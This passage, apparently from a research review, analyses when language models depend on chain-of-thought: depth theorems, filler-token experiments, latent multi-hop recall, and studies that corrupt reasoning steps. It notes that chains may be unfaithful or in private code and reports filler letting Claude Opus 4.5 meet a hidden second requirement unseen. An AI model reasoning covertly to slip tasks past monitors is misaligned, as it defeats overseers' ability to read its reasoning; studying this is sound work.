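### Necessity, depth and locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems from the observation that running a transformer a fixed number of times is like stacking a fixed number of shallow circuits, which produces another shallow circuit. A model limited to a fixed number of passes can therefore compute only what shallow circuits can, regardless of how it was trained.

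**Necessity.** Let a model write its chain, then replace the chain with something that does not depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The theorem states that

accuracy after erasing the chain ≤ ceiling

In the proof, the passes that wrote the original chain no longer matter because nothing from them reaches the answer. The remaining computation is a shallow replacement followed by one forward pass. On a maximally serial task, all accuracy above guessing therefore depends on the content of the chain. Filler adds width but no depth, so it can help only with work that fits within the depth ceiling.

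The theorem gives only an upper limit on what a model can do without a chain of thought. A model can perform well below that limit because it never learned to answer without one. A large drop in accuracy when the chain is removed therefore does not prove that a task is serial.

**Depth.** Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write the chain in the model's place. Its imitation error is the total variation distance between its chains and the model's, averaged over questions. This distance is 0 if the two produce every possible chain equally often and 1 if they never produce the same chain. The theorem states that

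accuracy with the model's own chain − ceiling ≤ imitation error

To prove it, He and colleagues replace the chain with the imitation. By the necessity theorem, accuracy with the imitation cannot exceed the ceiling. Swapping one set of chains for another can change accuracy by no more than the distance between them, so an imitation that greatly lowers accuracy must have a large error. For example, if a model gets 90% right on long A5 lists, every shallow imitation has an error of at least 0.88.

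It follows that some tokens in a successful chain must build on earlier tokens, over a number of rounds that grows with the input. The theorem does not specify how many rounds a given question needs, and it allows any amount of padding between them. It also does not require one written step per move, since a single pass can handle several moves.

**Locality.** A decoder is a shallow circuit that reads the question and the finished chain and predicts the correct answer. The theorem states that

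accuracy ≤ accuracy of the best shallow decoder

The best shallow decoder does at least as well as the model at getting the answer from the finished chain, because the model is itself a shallow decoder that produces its answer in one forward pass after the chain ends. Any serial work beyond that pass must therefore have happened by the time the chain was complete. The answer could have become available anywhere from the first line to the last, and a person may not be able to find it in the text.

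The theorems hold even if the chain is unreadable or unfaithful. A private code would work as long as later passes could use it. The serial steps do not have to be words either. Work by He and colleagues extends the argument to designs that feed a list of numbers, instead of a token, from one pass into the next, and the number of steps still has to grow with the input.

The results on serial tasks are also asymptotic, meaning that they hold once inputs are long enough. The required length depends on the network, and the theorems do not specify it, so they cannot show whether a particular model needs a chain of thought to answer a particular exam question.

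### Small networks trained on rearrangements

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on group word problems, which ask for the combined result of a list of up to 128 moves. Four-layer networks that learned to write the running result after each move solved the problems for the group A5 perfectly at every length. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks trained with reinforcement learning on lists of 32 moves scored 71% to 80% with their written steps and fell to the guessing rate without them.

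The control results weaken the evidence from the match with the predicted figure. The same chain-writing networks' accuracy also fell to chance on the clock-hand task, which a shallow circuit can solve completely. They had learned to depend on the chain whether or not the task required it, so this experiment cannot distinguish a limit of the architecture from a learned dependence on the chain.

Networks that learned to answer without any chain offer a better test. With 128 moves, they solved the clock-hand task completely but did no better than guessing on A5. On a second control group, A4 × Z5, they got about a quarter of the answers right. A shallow solution that gets 100% exists for that group, but the networks did not learn it.

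Networks with more layers could follow longer lists of moves without written steps. In a single pass, two-layer networks could follow about 8 moves of A5, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Accuracy collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, while eight layers still gave 89% at 64 moves. In this experiment, the networks received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of guidance cannot explain the failures. Because the task and training method were the same throughout, the results are strong evidence that depth itself limits what a network can do without writing.

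He and colleagues also trained networks to write only some of the running results, such as every second one. These networks never did better than guessing, and only a chain with one entry per move worked. The depth theorem does not predict this. Four layers were enough to follow 30 moves in one pass when training supplied the running results, so the networks should have been able to combine two moves per written step. Presumably they failed because the shorter chains were too hard to learn.

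### Open reasoning models

The researchers then gave the A5 problem to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed the rotations to apply, and gave the result of each rotation from every orientation. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. No model scored above 3% on lists of any length when it had filler in place of the chain, or no chain at all.

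He and colleagues present this as agreement with their theory, and the scores do stay near the guessing rate. But the depth limit probably doesn't explain failure on a list of four rotations, which a network with dozens of layers is deep enough to process. The models also scored no higher than 3% without a chain on the two control groups, where that limit doesn't apply. More likely, they had never learned to look up and combine rotations without writing out the steps. Even with full chains, all of them scored 7.5% or less on lists longer than eight, so their chains were also unreliable, although written steps make the task easy in principle.

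The last experiments used competition mathematics, where the ceiling is unknown. He and colleagues tested the largest Qwen3 model and three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They let each model finish its chain of thought, edited the chain, and then forced the model to answer immediately.

Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. The largest model lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Without a chain, the models still answered between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. The loss was roughly the same across sizes, so the larger models solved more problems without becoming less dependent on the chain. Models given further reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

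When the largest model saw only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain of thought on the 2024 AIME problems, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% of them correctly. The visible part already contained the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, so accuracy closely tracked how often the model could have copied the answer.

Copying also explains why shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy so little, by at most 4.5 points for any model on any of the three benchmarks. The order mattered while the model was working out the answer, but the chain already contained a sentence stating the result before it was shuffled, so the model only had to find that sentence. These models lose most of their accuracy without their reasoning, but a test of sentence order alone might suggest that they hardly rely on it.

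Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. The largest model's accuracy dropped to 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains. He and colleagues argue that putting the tokens back in order is serial work that a single pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that the scrambling removed the words that marked one number as the answer. It also destroyed information about the original order, which more computation could not reliably restore.

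### When a shallow solution exists but the model lacks it

Much of the arithmetic in these benchmarks falls within TC0. Shallow circuits can add a list of numbers or multiply two numbers, yet GPT-4 could hardly multiply three-digit numbers once random content replaced its written steps. The depth limit does not make written steps necessary for such a short calculation. It also cannot fully explain the gains Sprague and colleagues found on school arithmetic, where a problem usually takes only a few steps.

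A model can need its chain of thought either because no shallow circuit can do the task or because its training did not produce a circuit that can. More training might remove the need in the second case but not in the first, at least for long inputs. On ordinary benchmarks, erasing the chain leads to a wrong answer in both cases.

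## What models can work out without written steps

More training has removed the need for written steps in multiplication. GPT-4 could hardly multiply three-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but by July 2026 GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, got 98.5% of four-digit products right without doing so (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). When a model needs its chain of thought therefore depends on both the task and what the model has learned to compute internally.

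Researchers find that point by stopping the model from reasoning in text. They tell it to answer at once and show it examples that contain only questions and answers. If the provider allows it, they also begin the model's response with "Answer:" so that the next token has to begin the answer. In a variant of the test, they put filler tokens between the question and the answer. These carry no information about the question, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

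### Rows of dots in 2023 and 2024

Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain of thought with a row of dots, varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use dots in place of written steps. They trained a small four-layer network on the 3SUM puzzle, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The digits in each position are added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the numbers 10, 73 and 27 add up to zero because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in 0.

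One way to solve the puzzle is to add up every pair, which gives 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90, and then look for a third number that completes one of them. Here 90 and 10 make 00. The sums don't depend on each other, so six dots can each handle one pair at the same time, and a later layer can check for a match. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots. Networks that had to answer immediately did much worse on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

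The network learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written chains that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. It did not learn to use them from chains whose steps varied from problem to problem, as the steps in human explanations usually do. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler such as these dots.

### Thirteen models in 2026

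Larger models can benefit from filler text without special training. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them fairly easy. The model solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Repeating the question five times helped about as much. With written reasoning the model solved about 91%, so filler produced only a small part of the improvement that came from a chain of thought.

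Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks:

- Multiplying two four-digit numbers.
- Working out nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division.
- Counting the variables that a short piece of code assigns.

They used 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause". The table shows the accuracy of nine of the models when they answered immediately and when the filler was the numbers 1 to 100. It omits the variable-counting task because most of the models could already do it almost perfectly.

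| Model | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, immediate | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
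| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues report a largest gain of 13 points, which excludes Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic. That model often reasoned in text despite the instructions, and its provider did not let the researchers start its reply with "Answer:". They discarded the answers that contained reasoning, which probably left the easier problems. The reported margins of error imply that only about 80 of its 1,000 answers with filler remained, compared with about 400 without filler. By the same calculation, they kept nearly all of GPT-5.5's answers, so discarding answers cannot explain its 99.8%.

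The benefit also depended on the kind of filler and the number of examples in the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because they made it write at length instead of giving short answers, not because they made it worse at calculating.

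Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on prompts that included filler. Training shifted the model towards certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits, but filler gave it no advantage that persisted in tests after training. In another experiment, filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 meet a hidden second requirement without losing accuracy on its visible task.

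### What the network does at the filler positions

Better answers with filler do not prove that the network uses the extra positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-235B, mostly on the variable-counting task, where filler made of animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

They first used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a network into another. They copied the activations at the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any of the layers they tested from 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 50 recovered 54%, and copying from layer 70 onwards recovered nothing.

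The result for the earliest layers is less informative than it looks. At layer 0, the activations contain little besides the identity of the tokens, so patching them is almost the same as replacing one filler with the other. The decline in later layers is more useful, because it suggests that by about layer 70 the relevant information from the filler has already reached the rest of the network.

They also trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations averaged over the filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time when the filler was animal names and 55% when it was Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The activations therefore contained information about the answer, but probe results can't show that the model used it.

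The last method was attention masking, which stops some tokens from attending to others. On multiplication without examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler from attending to any of the text before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Because the filler could not have computed anything about a question it had no access to, the gain in this test must have come from something else, such as the answer's changed position or a different spread of attention.

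Other models do compute at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. One task gave the models equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asked a question such as "what is 3da − 79?" To answer, a model has to work out that 2ab is 102, da is 81 and 3da is 243, which gives 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

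Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values with the logit lens, which treats an activation in the middle of the network as if it were about to produce the next token. On questions that asked for the sum of two recalled facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was not.

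To test whether the model used these values, the researchers paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" that added the same number but relied on different facts. They then copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first question into the second. When the model answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in its ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Doing the same with the equations raised the first equation's answer from 236th to 15th place.

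This is much stronger evidence of computation than a gain in accuracy. It also fits the finding that filler did not help these models when it came before the question, where it could not attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues found the same for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Recalling facts in sequence

A model may need a chain of thought to connect facts it already knows, as well as to do arithmetic. For example, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call a question like this a two-hop question.

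In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, Greenblatt tested models on questions of this kind without a chain of thought. He chose facts that were unlikely to appear together in training data, so that a model could not simply have memorised the combined answer. The figures are for two, three and four hops:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
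| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | About chance |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% | About chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% | About chance |

Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. These results are somewhat uncertain because the model's provider does not let users turn reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he could not rule out that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning.

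Newer models generally do better, though Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts in this way by 2026. One of his test questions asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts.

The model probably fails at four hops because it struggles to recall the facts, not because of the depth limit. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, so it could follow four links in one pass when it only had to look them up. Recall may be harder because the layers that store the next fact come before the layer where the model obtains the previous one.

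Whether a model can combine two facts without a chain of thought also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A model can therefore know both facts and still need written steps to combine them.

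### Why filler adds width but not depth

These gains are compatible with the limit on serial tasks, because filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel but don't add serial steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives the same explanation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that slightly idealised transformers can solve every problem in TC0, and no others, if the number of filler tokens can grow polynomially with input length. Filler could therefore help with 3SUM or with adding many numbers, but not with long random lists of A5 moves if TC0 and NC1 differ.

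Even a problem inside TC0 may need an impractical amount of filler if the network's attention is more limited. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified model that must decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s. With a written chain of thought, the model needs a number of steps proportional to the string's length, but with only filler dots, the number of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of that length.

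The equations that DeepSeek V3 solved are probably not a counterexample, even though each step depends on the one before, because there are only four short steps and the network has about 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. The filler presumably made the model more reliable at a calculation it could already do in one pass.

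A different architecture could raise the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, under standard assumptions, a transformer can solve problems outside TC0 if it repeats some of its layers more often for longer inputs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much serial work an architecture allows without written steps. It builds on a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind, who measure the longest sequence of dependent calculations that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a token in the chain of thought.

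### Whether reasoning is mainly internal

Because models can do so much without writing, some researchers think most of the reasoning happens outside the chain of thought. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three views. The first is that reasoning happens mainly in the network's activations, and the text is a partial report of it. The second is that it happens mainly in the text. The third is that extra serial computation, in any form, produces most of the benefit.

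Wang considers the first view the best default. Activations often contain the answer before the text states it, and chains of thought often omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers have also improved models' reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. Wang accepts that the text matters more when a task forces the model to work through explicit steps.

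Wang also counts the gains from filler as support for the third view. That seems wrong, because filler adds parallel, not serial, computation.

Wang says a fair test of the second view would change only the meaning of the text and keep the amount of computation the same. Some experiments come close. ChatGPT lost much of its accuracy when Paul and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with one from a similar problem. He and colleagues' small networks did no better than guessing on A5 when filler replaced their written steps. Both results are hard to explain if the text is only a report.

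The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. The network computes every token internally, even when it needs a chain of thought to reach the answer. But on a long serial task, later forward passes depend on results that earlier passes wrote down, and changing those results changes the answer. Wang's default therefore suits tasks that fit into one pass better than tasks that need several. On nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, GPT-5.5 was almost always correct when it answered immediately, while GPT-5.2 was correct less than a quarter of the time.

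## How reliance grows as a task gets harder for the model

Models can differ greatly in how much of the same task they can do without a chain of thought, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 do on nested arithmetic. Lanham and colleagues' limited-ability explanation for AQuA and LogiQA suggests that a model relies on its chain when it can't do the task without one. Reliance would then depend on how hard a task is for a particular model, not just on whether the task is algebra or elementary science.

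If the rule is right, a stronger model should rely less on its chain of thought than a weaker one does on the same questions. A given model should also rely more on its chain of thought as questions of the same kind get harder.

### Eight tasks and a set of sums

Lanham and colleagues tested a series of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on their eight tasks. To save computing time, they compared only the model's answer after a complete chain of thought with its answer without one. This is early answering with the chain cut before its first sentence, and it predicted the results of their fuller tests well.

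On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six tasks (all except AQuA and LogiQA), the 13-billion-parameter model also relied on its chain more than the smaller models did, so reliance did not simply fall as models grew. The researchers suspected that the smaller models could not yet use a chain, since writing one raised their accuracy little or not at all.

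The eight tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems, where they could set the difficulty directly. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Given 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, for example, the largest model added the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then wrote the total, 492. Larger models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought more often than smaller ones. For models of any size, the two answers matched more often on easier sums.

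Both results fit the rule, but they follow almost automatically from accuracy. The models wrote out a number instead of choosing a letter, and two wrong numbers rarely match by chance. The answers with and without a chain of thought therefore match mainly when both are right, so the match rate can't be much higher than the model's accuracy without a chain. As sums get harder, that accuracy falls and measured reliance has to rise.

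Lanham and colleagues concluded from these experiments that getting a chain of thought that explains the answer may require using a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

### Models that favour a letter

A model can also give the same answer twice because it prefers a certain letter. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. In one extreme case, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, chose the same letter with and without a chain on all 500 of its ARC Easy questions. It was right on 22.8% of them, about as often as if it had guessed among four options. By the 2023 measure, this model ignores its chain completely, but its low accuracy makes clear that this isn't because it already knows the answers.

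The researchers corrected for this by asking each question again without a chain, with the options in a new order, and counting how often the model chose the same letter as before. Their normalised measure is

normalised rate = (same letter with and without a chain) / (same letter after shuffling the options)

With four options, a model that always answers A scores 1 / 1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. A model that answers every question correctly, both with and without a chain, scores 1 / 0.25 = 4, because shuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time. A score near 1 therefore means that guessing or a preference for certain letters can account for the matching answers.

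On the original measure, the Pythia models showed the same pattern as the 2023 series, with reliance highest at a middle size. Normalising the measure removed most of this peak. The smallest models had seemed not to rely on their chain of thought largely because they favoured particular answer letters.

Normalising also revealed a close link with accuracy. Across models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the original measure and 74% in the normalised one. The researchers concluded that the rate of changed answers is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it would imply that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful.

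The correlation is weaker evidence against the claim about reliance, because the rule predicts that accurate models will rely less on their chains. Part of the correlation also comes from the score's formula. As a model becomes more accurate, it chooses options by their content, so shuffling them changes its letter more often. This shrinks the denominator and raises the score, even if the chain changes the answer as often as before.

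In the Llama 2 family, whose models could beat guessing on the benchmarks, larger models still show less reliance after the correction. On ARC Easy, the answer stayed the same 76% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 92% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. On AQuA, the figure fell from 46% to 39%. None of the Llama 2 models did much better than guessing on AQuA without a chain. Adding a chain improved the largest model's score by about 9 points but did not improve the smallest model's.

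The Llama 2 results on addition support the rule less well. If reliance peaks at the size where models begin to succeed at a task, it should peak at a larger size for three-digit sums than for two-digit ones, but it peaked at 13 billion parameters for both. The experiment compared only three sizes, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Corrupting one step

Comparing answers with and without a chain doesn't show whether the model follows the reasoning in the chain. In September 2026, Jia and Mu tested this with a variant of the 2023 mistakes test, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with a chain of at least three steps. They then corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue to an answer within the same reply.

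Suppose someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the model writes that the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The experimenters change this step so that she buys 7 apples and has 12. They then put the continuation into one of three classes:

- Bypass: the model carries on with 8 apples as if nothing had happened.
- Self-correction: the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and returns to 8.
- Error propagation: the model carries on with 12 and gives a wrong answer.

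On GSM8K, Jia and Mu's edits either changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they used five kinds of text edit: asserting a wrong option with great confidence, ruling out the right option, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy and denying a fact. In one example, they replaced a step about mitochondria with a claim that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus. The procedure produced 21,238 continuations from 7,691 questions.

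A second language model classified the unclear cases, and how it divided them between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on its prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, it labelled between 4% and 89% of the continuations that reached the right answer as bypass. The rate of error propagation did not change with the prompt, because that class requires a wrong final answer. It is therefore the only one of the three classes that can be used to compare tasks.

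### More errors followed on harder tasks

The table gives results for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly before any editing.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |
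| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% |

For both models, error propagation rises as accuracy falls. On every collection, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more of the planted errors, which fits the same pattern.

GSM8K differs from the other collections in both difficulty and the kind of edit. Comparing subjects within MMLU controls for the kind of edit, because every subject has four options per question and received the same five text edits. Gemma's error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the latter figure is based on only 54 continuations. Error propagation was generally higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate. Gemma was right 93% of the time in high-school psychology and 36% of the time in college mathematics, where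 error propagation was 52.2%. Across the 16 subjects for which Jia and Mu list both figures, the correlation between accuracy and error propagation is −0.96.

They also tested the two missing combinations of edit type and task difficulty. For GSM8K, they rewrote the text edits as false numerical statements, and they applied numerical edits to multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows Gemma's error propagation for each combination.

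| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Error propagation is 61 points higher on the harder problems for numerical edits and 12 points higher for text edits. The kind of edit hardly matters on GSM8K but makes a 46-point difference on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu explain that a numerical edit damages the calculation itself only if the task is arithmetic. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical edits led to errors less often than text edits.

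The size of a numerical error made little difference. Raising a number by 1 led to error propagation of 6.1% on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, while doubling it and adding 3 led to 8.6% and 64.5%. The fairest comparison is between 8.6% and 64.5%, because the 3.9% in the table also includes swapped operators, which Gemma seldom followed.

The contrast was similar for Llama, where numerical edits led to errors about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% of the time on multistep arithmetic. The text edits on GSM8K did not work as a test, because in 97.7% of cases Llama gave the asserted number as its final answer and wrote nothing more.

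### What the 98.8% figure measures

Jia and Mu fitted a logistic regression to all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations to predict the chance of error propagation. They report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the kind of edit for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, and explained deviance is the improvement in fit from adding the factors of interest. The error rates they report imply that the whole regression removes only about 11% of the total deviance, so it leaves most of the variation in whether Gemma follows a particular error unexplained.

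This regression uses a difficulty scale with four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. Any other difference between these collections, such as subject or answer format, therefore also counts as difficulty. The top level contained only numerical edits, so the regression could attribute their 64.5% to difficulty, even though text edits to the same kind of problem gave 18.6%. The 18.6% is less than half the BIG-Bench Hard average for text edits, so it is doubtful that multistep arithmetic belongs at the top level. The 98.8% fell only to about 97% when the researchers merged the top two levels or changed the order in which the factors entered the regression, but neither check addresses these problems.

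### Lucky answers, scoring errors and stated answers

Jia and Mu kept only the questions that the model initially answered correctly, discarding 14% of GSM8K but 42% of BIG-Bench Hard. They argue that this filter biases the results in the same direction at every difficulty. The bias is probably larger on harder questions, because more of the correct answers there are lucky.

If a model guessed among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, luck would account for about 59% of its right answers in college mathematics, where its accuracy is 36%, but less than 3% in high-school psychology, where its accuracy is 93%. Almost any disturbance might change a lucky answer. Rewording a step without changing its meaning would show how often this happens, but all seven edits change the meaning. There is some evidence that the content of the edits mattered, since continuations that ended in an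 error repeated more of the edit's distinctive words than continuations classed as bypass did.

The automatic error labels are another weakness. Two people independently checked 500 of Gemma's continuations and always agreed with each other on whether the model had made an error, but they often disagreed with the automatic label for BIG-Bench Hard. The program that extracted the answers sometimes mistook a stray letter A for the model's choice or found no answer at all. In a small random sample, the two checkers found errors in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found errors in 15% of the MMLU continuations and none of the GSM8K ones.

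The order of the three collections stays the same, but the human figures are based on only 6 errors in 25 continuations for BIG-Bench Hard and 4 in 27 for MMLU, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Extreme rates on parts of BIG-Bench Hard, such as 96.8% on identifying geometric shapes, may also include scoring errors.

Some of the text edits state a wrong answer, and models of this size tend to copy stated answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* tested models on correct reasoning that ended with a wrong final answer. Models of about 7 billion parameters from three families answered correctly at most 2% of the time, whereas a model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Copying may help explain why confidently asserting a wrong option misled Gemma in 31.0% of MMLU continuations, while denying a fact did so in only 8.5%.

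The numerical edits largely avoid these three problems because a model seldom gets a numerical answer right by luck, a program can score the answers reliably, and most of the edits change an intermediate value. The rise from 8.6% to 64.5% is therefore better evidence than the 98.8% figure, though it compares only two sets of problems. The differences within MMLU are also good evidence, because the human checks confirmed the error labels there, but luck probably makes them look larger than they are.

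Accuracy does not fully predict error propagation. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard had similar accuracy, 55% and 58%, but error propagation was 12.4% for Llama and 40.9% for Gemma. Scoring errors could explain some of this gap. Training also matters. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was less accurate than Gemma on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard but followed far fewer of the errors.

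### A hard task or a weak model

A model may follow an error planted in its chain of thought because its answer depends on the chain, or because it is too weak to notice the error. Jia and Mu acknowledge that accuracy reflects both the difficulty of the task and the competence of the model. They also measured accuracy with a chain of thought, whereas the rule concerns what a model can do without one.

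One way to separate these is to test different models on the same problems. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of correct solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They then repeated the test with a false equation in those steps. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, correct opening | Accuracy, false equation |
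|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Given the opening of a correct solution, all but the smallest model could nearly always finish it. An error in the opening reduced the small models' accuracy by a third or more but had almost no effect on the large ones. In one problem, the false equation was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo, worked out 33 from the question and reached the right total. The openings came from the benchmark's solutions, so models may treat their own chains of thought differently.

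These results suggest that stronger models rely less on their written reasoning, but a newer experiment found the opposite. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a puzzle with four boxes that hold the letters A to D. The model reads a list of swaps, writes the contents of every box after each swap, and gives the final arrangement. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one and checked whether the model continued from the replacement.

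Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C and D after the first swap, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3. The correct result is B, C, A, D. If the experimenter changes the written arrangement to D, A, C, B, a model that relies on its chain of thought will write D, C, A, B.

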